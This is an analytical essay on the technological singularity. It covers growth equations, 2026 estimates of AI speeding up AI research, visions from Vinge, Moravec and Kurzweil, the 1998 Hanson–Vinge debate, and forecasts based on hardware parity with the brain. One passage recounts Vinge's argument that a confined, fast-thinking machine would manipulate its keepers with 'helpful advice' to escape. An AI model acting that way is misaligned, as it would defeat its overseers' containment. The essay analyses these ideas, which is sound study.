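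If X starts at X<sub>0</sub>, the solution for φ = 1 is the exponential curve X = X<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. For any other value of φ it is

X = [X<sub>0</sub><sup>1−φ</sup> + (1 − φ)gt]<sup>1/(1−φ)</sup>

The table shows three cases, all starting at 1 and growing at first by 10 per cent a year (g = 0.1).

| Year | φ = ½ | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
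| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no value |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | no value |

With φ = ½ the formula becomes (1 + 0.05t)². X grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last, about eight years, then twelve, then seventeen. With φ = 1 every doubling takes about seven years. With φ = 2 the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is infinite in year 10. If X starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1/[(φ − 1)g] years for any φ above 1.

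Values of φ just above and just below 1 lead to very different results in the long run, but to similar ones for a surprisingly long time. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, technology becomes a thousand times better after about 100 years if φ is 0.9, 69 years if φ is 1 and 50 years if φ is 1.1. In the last case, the formula doesn't reach infinity until year 100. For a thousandfold improvement, g therefore matters as well as whether φ is above 1.

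The equation also includes the time each step takes, which Chalmers's thesis leaves out. If every machine were 10 per cent better than its designer but took 20 per cent longer to design, the chain of better machines would never end, but growth would become slower and slower. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because the designers would run on very fast hardware.

Economists tend to avoid values of φ above 1. Sandberg quotes two conditions that some of them impose on any plausible history of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date, and it must not start from zero at a finite past date. Only φ = 1 satisfies both. Sandberg objects that a simple model doesn't have to hold for all time, so a curve with φ above 1 might still describe several decades well.

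### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in the 2001 version that Sandberg summarises, says that progress speeds up because the methods that one stage of evolution produces help to create the next. The law applies to evolution in general, of both species and tools, so it doesn't depend on a machine that redesigns itself. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new method then replaces it and growth continues.

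Kurzweil assumes that technology advances in proportion to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to how fast technology advances. These assumptions give φ = 1 and ordinary exponential growth. He then assumes that the resources available for computing grow exponentially and multiply the growth of knowledge. Knowledge W therefore follows a double exponential of the form exp(Ce<sup>kt</sup>), where C and k are constants.

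For example, suppose the resources double every decade and knowledge doubles once in the first decade. Knowledge then doubles twice in the second decade, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. After forty years it has grown 32,768-fold, compared with 16-fold under ordinary exponential growth. Even so, it remains finite at every date.

Sandberg questions the assumption that resources grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. Greater knowledge ought to make the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more computers. If knowledge affects resources at all, he argues, the equations behave as they do when φ is above 1, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. So Kurzweil gets a double exponential only by leaving out feedback that his own law seems to include.

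Kurzweil defended his choice in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He suggested that a network of n people is worth about n × log n, because each person gains only a little when the number of users doubles. This produces double exponential growth, but squaring the logarithm in the equation makes the solution infinite. Kurzweil also rejected faster growth because he found infinite information implausible, much as the economists did.

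The law also assumes that a new method will be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. This has often happened in computing, but it does not follow from the equations.

### Research gets harder

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. One is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The best documented is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easily caught fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer.

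His main example comes from a study of research productivity in several industries by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by using vastly more labour and capital. In medicine, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In farming, rich countries raised research spending by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

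The usual reply is that these figures describe human researchers, who take more than twenty years to raise and train. The owner of a trained program can copy it onto every available computer. In Solomonoff's model of this idea, money buys artificial researchers, and a larger research community improves computers faster. If computing power per dollar initially doubled every four years, growth in the model would become infinite between four and five years after machines became about as capable as human researchers. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays this only until about year 21.

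In an economic model by Robin Hanson, also described by Sandberg, growth speeds up even if machines don't make invention faster. Factories can produce machine workers to meet demand, while human workers take years to grow up. The economy in this model would grow at least ten times as fast as it does now, doubling within months.

Thorstad accepts that artificial researchers would have advantages, but says that the easy discoveries would be just as depleted for them. That is true, but the supply of researchers might still grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. We can compare the two using Bloom's figure for computer chips. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed to keep it doubling rose eighteen-fold. Each doubling therefore required about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. A team of fixed size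 would have fallen steadily behind, but it could have kept pace if each doubling had also made its researchers 15 per cent more productive.

Economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*, they put the decline in research productivity that Bloom reported into a growth model and still found hyperbolic growth under conservative settings. The article objects that their result depends on new knowledge fully offsetting the diminishing returns to other inputs. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since nobody disputes that growth can explode if the benefits of knowledge spread widely enough.

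### Better computers and better designers

The copying argument works only if better computers also make better researchers. Thorstad doubts that the researchers improve in proportion to the computers. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and he thinks anyone who believes this should explain what it means. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

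These results depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points improves the odds against the same opponent about tenfold, and a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Walsh (2016) makes the general point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers grants this too. The useful measurement is how much a better machine speeds up the design of the next one, since neither chess ratings nor transistor counts can settle whether the change would run away.

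Walsh, an AI researcher, expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years but did not expect runaway improvement. He thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving. People can get better at almost any task, but they find it very hard to get better at learning. He observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the design of neural networks, and people had made every improvement to the learning algorithms.

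The observation was fair in 2016 but no longer holds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have recently beaten the best known solutions to some optimisation problems. In tests based on AI research, current models generally do better on optimisation than people given eight to forty hours, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems. Walsh's distinction still explains this uneven record, because a model can be excellent at tuning code and poor at working out why a large experiment failed.

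He also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold, since it is only one part of a spectrum that runs upwards from the cockroach. People, or the machine they build, may not be intelligent enough to start a chain reaction. Chalmers can agree with much of this. He notes that a system well below human level could start the chain reaction if it were good enough at improving itself, so the important threshold might be above or below the human level.

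### Ceilings and slow parts

Exponential growth in anything physical must end. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Knowledge might escape this limit for a while, because a better idea doesn't have to take up more room. Sandberg puts the theoretical maximum for the information in a one-kilogram object a metre in size at about 10<sup>43</sup> bits, which is finite but leaves room for a great deal of growth.

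If there is only a finite amount to discover, a logistic equation is more suitable:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

K is the ceiling and r is a constant. As X approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, so the S-curve flattens. Critics and enthusiasts could both accept this equation and disagree only about K. The singularity would be a disappointment if K were only twice human ability, but a K of a million times human ability would allow everything Good described to happen before the curve levelled off.

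Chalmers thinks the limit on intelligence is probably high. Evolution doesn't select for the best possible mind, so it would be surprising if it had recently produced one. Walsh agrees that people are probably not at the limit, but sees little reason to think it is far above them. He points to regularities in complex systems that nobody would have guessed from physics, such as the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. Intelligence may have a similar limit. Chalmers argues more convincingly that the limit is somewhat above human intelligence, but his argument doesn't establish that it is vastly above.

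His second defence is that even if nobody can design a much cleverer mind, engineers could run many copies of a good one at great speed. In his reply, he imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Manhattan Project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Faster thinking would have shortened the calculations but not most of the construction.

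Thorstad makes the same kind of objection about algorithms. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware production has slow parts too, including mines, power stations and chip factories. The smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across, and each new generation of factories costs more.

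Some problems also get harder faster than computers improve. If each extra item in a planning problem doubles the number of possibilities, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Walsh thinks such problems will limit even a superhuman machine, though he admits that AI programs usually look for good answers rather than perfect ones. It is difficult to know how much this limit matters, because a self-improving machine only needs to find a successor better than itself.

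### Measurements of AI research

For most of this argument's history, nobody could measure φ for AI, because AI did very little AI research. Cunningham and colleagues have now made a rough estimate. They are mostly economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if human researchers and computing power stopped growing in number and quantity. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and the condition for it is the same as φ above 1 in the growth equation.

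They break the feedback into three numbers and multiply them. If the product is more than 1, acceleration sustains itself.

The return to research compares progress with effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that they need about a third as much computing to reach a given level of ability. Staff numbers and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put the return at about 1, which means that researchers must double their effort each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing.

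The next number is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The value used is about 6.5, which works out at roughly 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

The last number, how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research, is the least certain. Given the other two, acceleration would sustain itself if each point added at least 15 per cent. The paper estimates from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would make researchers about 50 per cent more productive, but they would need to become twice as productive to keep up the pace. On these figures the feedback is too weak to run away, although the authors think it has been getting stronger.

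The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Their list of earlier estimates includes one from 2026 in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent would be above it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort has recently grown much faster than the calculation assumes, so the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

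The productivity figures are no firmer. METR surveyed technical workers, who thought AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the figure at about 4 times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic chose what to count in the last two cases, and lines of code are a poor measure of research because a good idea may need only a few. Cunningham and colleagues think the sizes of these effects are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. They would like randomised trials, and they found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.

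Copying may also help less than Solomonoff's model suggests, because a million copies of a good researcher would have to share the same computers for their experiments. According to one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. The benefit of copying therefore depends largely on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. A 2025 study of this question by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu was inconclusive.

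Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways that strong feedback could still have limited effects. AI might speed up only the parts of research where success is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress would speed up briefly, then stop when the remaining work was the kind that AI did badly. Or AI might improve rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at the work that makes up most of the economy.

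Money could strengthen the loop in the meantime. More capable models bring in more revenue, which their owners spend on chips and data to make the next models more capable. This feedback could accelerate progress even where better algorithms alone would not, but only as fast as investment and construction allow.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model, based on the "reproduction number" used for epidemics. Here the number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices any acceleration, and progress can be very fast while it is still below 1. The recent record is consistent with a number below 1, since companies have been tripling their staff and experimental computing every year,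 which would produce rapid progress even without help from AI.

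## What is supposed to happen to human civilisation, and could anyone foresee it?

If the feedback runs away, people will no longer be the most capable minds on Earth. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that soon after people gained the means to create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". Greater minds would then drive events, whether or not any people survived. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected machines to overtake the unaided brain, but they were much more optimistic about the outcome.

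### Extinct, retired or merged

Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. A world of greater minds would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or handling lower functions inside a larger mind. Some of these workers might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so dedicated to one task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in the 1990s. They might be the closest thing to human beings in the new world, though none of them would have to be flesh and blood.

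In Vinge's best case, people would become their own successors. They would treat anyone who stayed unaltered kindly, perhaps even letting them believe they were the masters of godlike slaves. Lives might last as long as the universe. Vinge saw problems even here, because a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live much longer it would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it had once been.

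Vinge doubted that governments could prevent any of this. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else finished it first. Builders could put rules into the machine, but he expected rules strict enough to be safe to make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. This argument shows that restraint would put those who practise it at a disadvantage, but not that restraint is impossible. Vinge compared people to those who start an avalanche, and thought they could still influence how it began.

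In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its knowledge and culture but not its genes. In a later scenario, which Moravec set out in his book *Robot* and Vinge mentions, old-style humans keep the Earth while hard competition goes on everywhere else. Robots run the companies, and people live by taxing them.

Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes people who replace more and more of their biology, live as long as they choose, and make almost any product from cheap materials and information. He regards the result as a human civilisation because its machines will have developed from ours.

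Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge disagree most about who would make the decisions. Moravec's retired humans still pass laws, but only for as long as the robots obey them. Kurzweil says humans stay in charge, but he counts enhanced people as human, and by his own figures for the growth of machine intelligence, their biological brains would contribute almost nothing to their decisions. Vinge's best case is nearly the same future, but he called it the end of the human era. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who counts as human. In all three futures, people with unenhanced brains have little power beyond what the greater minds allow them.

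### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

These descriptions seem to contradict Vinge's own claim that nobody can foresee what happens after greater minds arrive. Predicting a greater mind's particular decisions may well take an equally clever mind, but the results may not be as hard to predict.

Yudkowsky explains the difference in *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay about chess. When he plays someone better than himself, he can't predict their moves, but he can predict that they will win. A surprising move makes him more confident of losing, because it probably means that his opponent saw something he missed.

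He then imagines a computer that imitates Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. For every position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move, and the computer chooses at random according to those probabilities. Yudkowsky is then exactly as unsure of the computer's next move as he would be of Kasparov's. But he expects Kasparov to win, whereas the computer will play much worse because it will sometimes make dreadful moves. The same uncertainty about moves can therefore go with very different expectations about the result.

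One of the essay's readers added that an opponent who moves at random is also full of surprises, but these make you more confident of winning. To predict who will win, you need to know how good the other player is and what that player wants, as well as whether their moves will surprise you.

In chess, a player's rating shows how strong they are, and everyone is trying to win. People might know neither the ability nor the goal of a superintelligence. If they knew its goal was to get as much electricity as possible, they could predict that it would build power stations, even if they couldn't design one themselves. Without knowing its goal, they could predict much less. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would get its values from the people who made it, unless they made a serious mistake, so forecasters could start from the values those people were likely to have. He also saw that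 if the singularity were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could know whether any action would help.

### Faster minds and different minds

What people can foresee also depends on how the greater mind surpasses ours. Vinge calls a mind weakly superhuman if it is like ours but runs faster, and strongly superhuman if it is a better kind of mind.

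Vinge introduced the weak kind while arguing against Drexler, who thought people could safely confine superhuman machines and examine their results. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house, whose masters think a million times more slowly. If a master took a minute to answer a question, the prisoner would feel a wait of almost two years. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He expected a mind this fast to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would feel to it like more than fifty thousand years.

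We can say a fair amount about this prisoner. It would probably be bored and lonely, and it would want to get out, because we would. Waiting for experiments would hold it back. A one-day laboratory experiment would last about 2,700 years of its own time, so it would make progress much faster in mathematics than in medicine.

We have less basis for predicting what strongly superhuman minds would do. In Vinge's description, they could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. Forecasts about society usually assume separate people who remain the same people over time, and so do property, contracts and criminal punishment. If two minds merged, borrowed money and then split into five, it would be hard to say who owed the debt. Vinge thought that even good and evil, as we understand them, assume isolated minds joined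 by slow connections.

In an essay attached to his 1998 comments, Vinge nevertheless suggested bacteria and companies as two models for such a world. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so even the losers in a competition can contribute to later solutions. Companies merge, split up and fail, but few people die as a result and much of the companies' knowledge survives. He thought competition between superhuman minds might be more like this than like animals killing one another. He was guessing, since he considered such a world beyond human knowledge, and he joked elsewhere in the discussion that he had no business doing so.

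### The 1998 debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. A two-week discussion, open to anyone, followed on the Extropians' email list in September 1998.

Hanson, an economist, argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms, even if a goldfish could not. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. He had also begun to find a tamer picture of superhumanity plausible, in which the conscious part of a greater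 mind is no deeper than a person's but has an enormous unconscious organisation beneath it. Such a mind would resemble someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the popular comparison between people and insects. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argues that a butterfly has a crude but useful model of the world, in which large animals are things to avoid. This model works for people, who sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans without understanding them at all. We might likewise make correct predictions about greater minds, but only simple ones. Such predictions would be of limited use, since a butterfly's model can't warn it that someone will build a car park over its meadow.

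Damien Sullivan, another participant, thought much of what people expected from the singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and the head of a large company bases decisions on far more work than one person could do. His examples support Hanson, because people live with things that none of them can understand alone.

Hanson then wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion more years of technology might produce a world we can't imagine. He asked why Vinge expected something like it within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

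Vinge's reason was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, whereas people can try it out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such trials faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that progress had become much faster over the previous hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. It had also barely accelerated over the previous century, when computers became much faster.

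Finney replied that other causes could explain the earlier acceleration, and that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Once they provided nearly all of it, problem-solving might grow as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that even then, problem-solving would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. An economy that doubled every two years would still be astonishing by ordinary standards, since it would be 32 times larger after a decade.

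Hanson's history shows that growth can speed up without faster thinking, but not that faster thinking would have no effect. His point about computers was harder for Vinge to answer. Finney's threshold could explain their disappointing record, but a threshold at an unknown level could explain any disappointing record.

Yudkowsky made a bolder case, a version of Solomonoff's speed explosion. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of feedback, not as a technical argument. He still expected the singularity to come between one hour and one year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability. His claim that hardware could change that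 quickly relied on Drexler's assurance that very fast manufacturing was possible, so his timetable depends on the unsettled dispute about assemblers.

There was more agreement about physics. Vinge accepted that some clearly stated goals would be impossible for any mind. Relativity, for example, appears to rule out sending signals faster than light. But he rejected the physicist Gregory Benford's suggestion that superhumans would still depend on everyone else for their physical needs, because he expected them to build their own infrastructure soon.

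Hanson eventually gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had decided that Vinge's concept meant little more than big changes when superhumans arrive, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions on how soon or how fast. Vinge had just ranked the possibilities, which he called a foolish bet. He put a very sudden takeoff in a widely distributed network first, and second he put no singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Ranking such different outcomes next to each other shows that Vinge was very uncertain, so his ranking shouldn't be read as a confident forecast.

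### Bill Joy's warning

Vinge thought that a sudden takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly possibilities. Two countries would each believe that the first to build a superintelligence would win for ever, and would take greater and greater risks in the final hours. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy described a danger that did not require any superhuman mind.

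Joy pointed out that a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would depend mostly on knowledge, so a small group or even one person might be able to cause a disaster. The products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A replicator that weighed one gram and doubled every hour would reach about a million tonnes in forty hours, if it had enough energy and material. Joy proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, with inspections like those for weapons treaties.

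Kurzweil agreed about the danger but opposed a broad ban. He said it would require something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not develop defences. He took some comfort from the fact that defenders had kept computer viruses, which also copy themselves, to the level of a nuisance.

His objection to a broad ban is stronger than his comparison with computer viruses. The owner of an infected computer can restore it from a backup, but nobody can revive a person killed by an engineered disease. Programmers can also send out a fix for a computer virus within hours, while a vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture. Joy's three technologies also differ in how speculative they are. If Smalley was right about assemblers, replicating nanomachines of Drexler's kind may be impossible, but the biological part of Joy's warning would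 still hold because bacteria and viruses already replicate.

### A religious hope in technical dress?

The singularity resembles a religious prophecy in which a great event soon ends the present age, immensely powerful beings appear, and believers may escape death. Critics have called it "the rapture of the nerds". The comparison with religion also came up throughout the 1998 debate. The novelist David Brin placed the idea in a long tradition of hoping to transcend the human condition through knowledge and skill, which he called techno-transcendentalism. Sandberg complained that the word "unknowable" ended discussion in the same way as "It is the Will of God", and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it like that.

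Yudkowsky answered with a mock chapter of scripture, among the posts by Finney and colleagues, in which each expert sees the singularity in terms of their own field. Vinge, a mathematician, sees models breaking down, and Hanson, an economist, sees a rapid but knowable revolution. People who study the spread of ideas see only "another apocalypse meme". The joke is fair, because sceptics also have professional habits that shape what they see.

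The resemblance can't show that the claim is false. People wanted to fly for thousands of years, and their longing had no bearing on whether an aeroplane would work. But the resemblance is a reason to give less weight to believers' confidence. Suppose nine in ten enthusiasts would predict a singularity if one were coming, and eight in ten would predict it even if one weren't, because they wanted it. An enthusiast's prediction should then raise the odds of a singularity by only an eighth. Anyone can still check the enthusiasts' arguments about hardware and feedback without having to trust the people who make them.

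Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he thought that researchers who deny having any bias deceive themselves. Yudkowsky's case appealed to him strongly, which made him wary. Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and inevitable. Many successful ideologies have made the same pair of claims, Vinge noted, and sometimes the claims are true.

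The charge most weakens the strong claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. If that claim is true, no evidence about that world can count against what people hope for. The charge weakens Good's mechanism much less, because the mechanism can fail in ways that people would notice.

Vinge sketched how someone in 2050 might explain why no singularity had come. He invented a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If computers went from a million operations per second to a trillion, software would become only twice as effective. He didn't claim the law was true, but he thought a long run of painful failures in large software systems would be a sign that it was.

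## How were dates worked out from the growth of computer power?

Many of the best-known dates for the singularity start from a calculation about computer hardware. The forecaster estimates how many operations a human brain performs each second, extends the trend in computing power until a machine reaches that number, and then adds some time for software. One formula covers the hardware part:

years to parity = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(brain estimate ÷ present power)

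The logarithm gives the number of doublings that separate the computer from the brain. Suppose a brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and a computer performs 10<sup>8</sup>. The brain is a million times more powerful, and twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million. Computers would therefore match the brain in twenty years if their power doubled every year, or in forty years if it doubled every two.

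At hardware parity, a machine has enough raw power to do what a brain does, but it may lack the software to do it. The forecaster must also decide which machine to measure, because the largest supercomputer reaches any given level of power decades before a $1,000 computer does. Some dates that seem to contradict each other are for machines at different prices.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec came to the question through robot vision, after finding in the early 1970s that the computers in AI laboratories were far too slow for even simple vision in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he first estimated the computing power needed by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. The result was about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, while the laboratories' machines could do only a million. In 1974 he thought that an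 effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. He repeated the ten-year estimate in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, but nobody funded the project.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he wanted a firmer estimate, so he looked for a piece of nervous tissue that does a job programmers also know how to do. He chose the retina, which detects edges and movement before the image reaches the brain. The fullest version of the sum is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*:

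- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports on edges or movement in a small patch of the image.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

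Ten years earlier, in 1988, he had multiplied the same figure for the retina by only 10,000, based on the number of neurons. That gave ten trillion operations per second, which he compared in *The Universal Robot* to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change raised his estimate tenfold without any new measurements of the brain.

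Moravec offered two checks on the larger number. The first was memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio that computers have usually had. The second was chess. Moravec calculated that Deep Blue, when playing chess, was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were nearly equal. This check is weak because nobody knows what fraction Kasparov used, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power to win.

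According to Moravec, the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every twelve months by the late 1990s. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a human-like mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. The two dates are consistent, because a ten-thousandfold difference in price is about thirteen doublings, or twenty years at eighteen months each. In 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher, but he also expected faster progress, so he still expected a personal computer to match it before 2030.

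He thought the date that mattered was when cheap machines would match the brain's computing power. He saw no reason to "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. In his view, a supercomputer could therefore match the brain years before anyone used one to build a mind.

Moravec (1998) expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it, predicting in *Robot* that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He expected commercial robots to repeat the evolution of the brain in stages. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* dates the first stage, robots with minds like a lizard's, to 2010 and the last, a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities, to 2040. The gap of a decade or more between hardware and mind comes from a judgement about how long these stages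 would take, not from the formula.

In *Re*, a post to an email list, Finney (1999) noticed that Moravec's date had moved back by at least ten years in about ten years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier date was for computing power and the later one was for intelligence. Moravec lengthened his forecast again in 2009. Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, quotes him as writing that year that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that computers would need another twenty or thirty years. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown, and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier estimates.

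Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that a New York magazine journalist recently asked Moravec whether his 1988 forecast still held, and he answered that it was more or less on track. The headline gives 2028 as his date for human-level AI. On his graph, that is the year when the line for the computer's computing power crosses the line for the brain's.

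### Vinge's window

Vinge gave no formula for his window of 2005 to 2030. The nearest thing to a calculation in his 1993 paper is an account of a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window fits just inside that range.

Vinge's window fits the date of hardware parity with the brain more closely than his view of software would suggest. He expected programmers to make many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. That ought to push the whole window later than parity. He did not say how much more powerful the hardware had to be, but if it were a hundred times, the delay would be about seven years with yearly doubling and thirteen with doubling every two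 years.

Some participants thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. By the formula, closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years, so a supercomputer would match the brain between 2025 and 2058. But Vinge thought that in this case engineers would become unable to manage the complexity of new designs, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity might never happen.

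### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom (1998) stated his inputs more openly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. His upper estimate of the brain's computing power multiplies about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by about 5,000 synapses per neuron, about 100 signals per second per synapse, and perhaps 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounds to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. His lower estimate is Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>, which assumes that a clever program can imitate a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

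The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom considered doubling times of twelve and eighteen months, and arrived at these dates:

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Formula, 12 months | Formula, 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015–2024 |
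| 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | not given separately |

The rounding makes little difference. His later pair of dates matches the unrounded product exactly, so he may have rounded the number only in the text.

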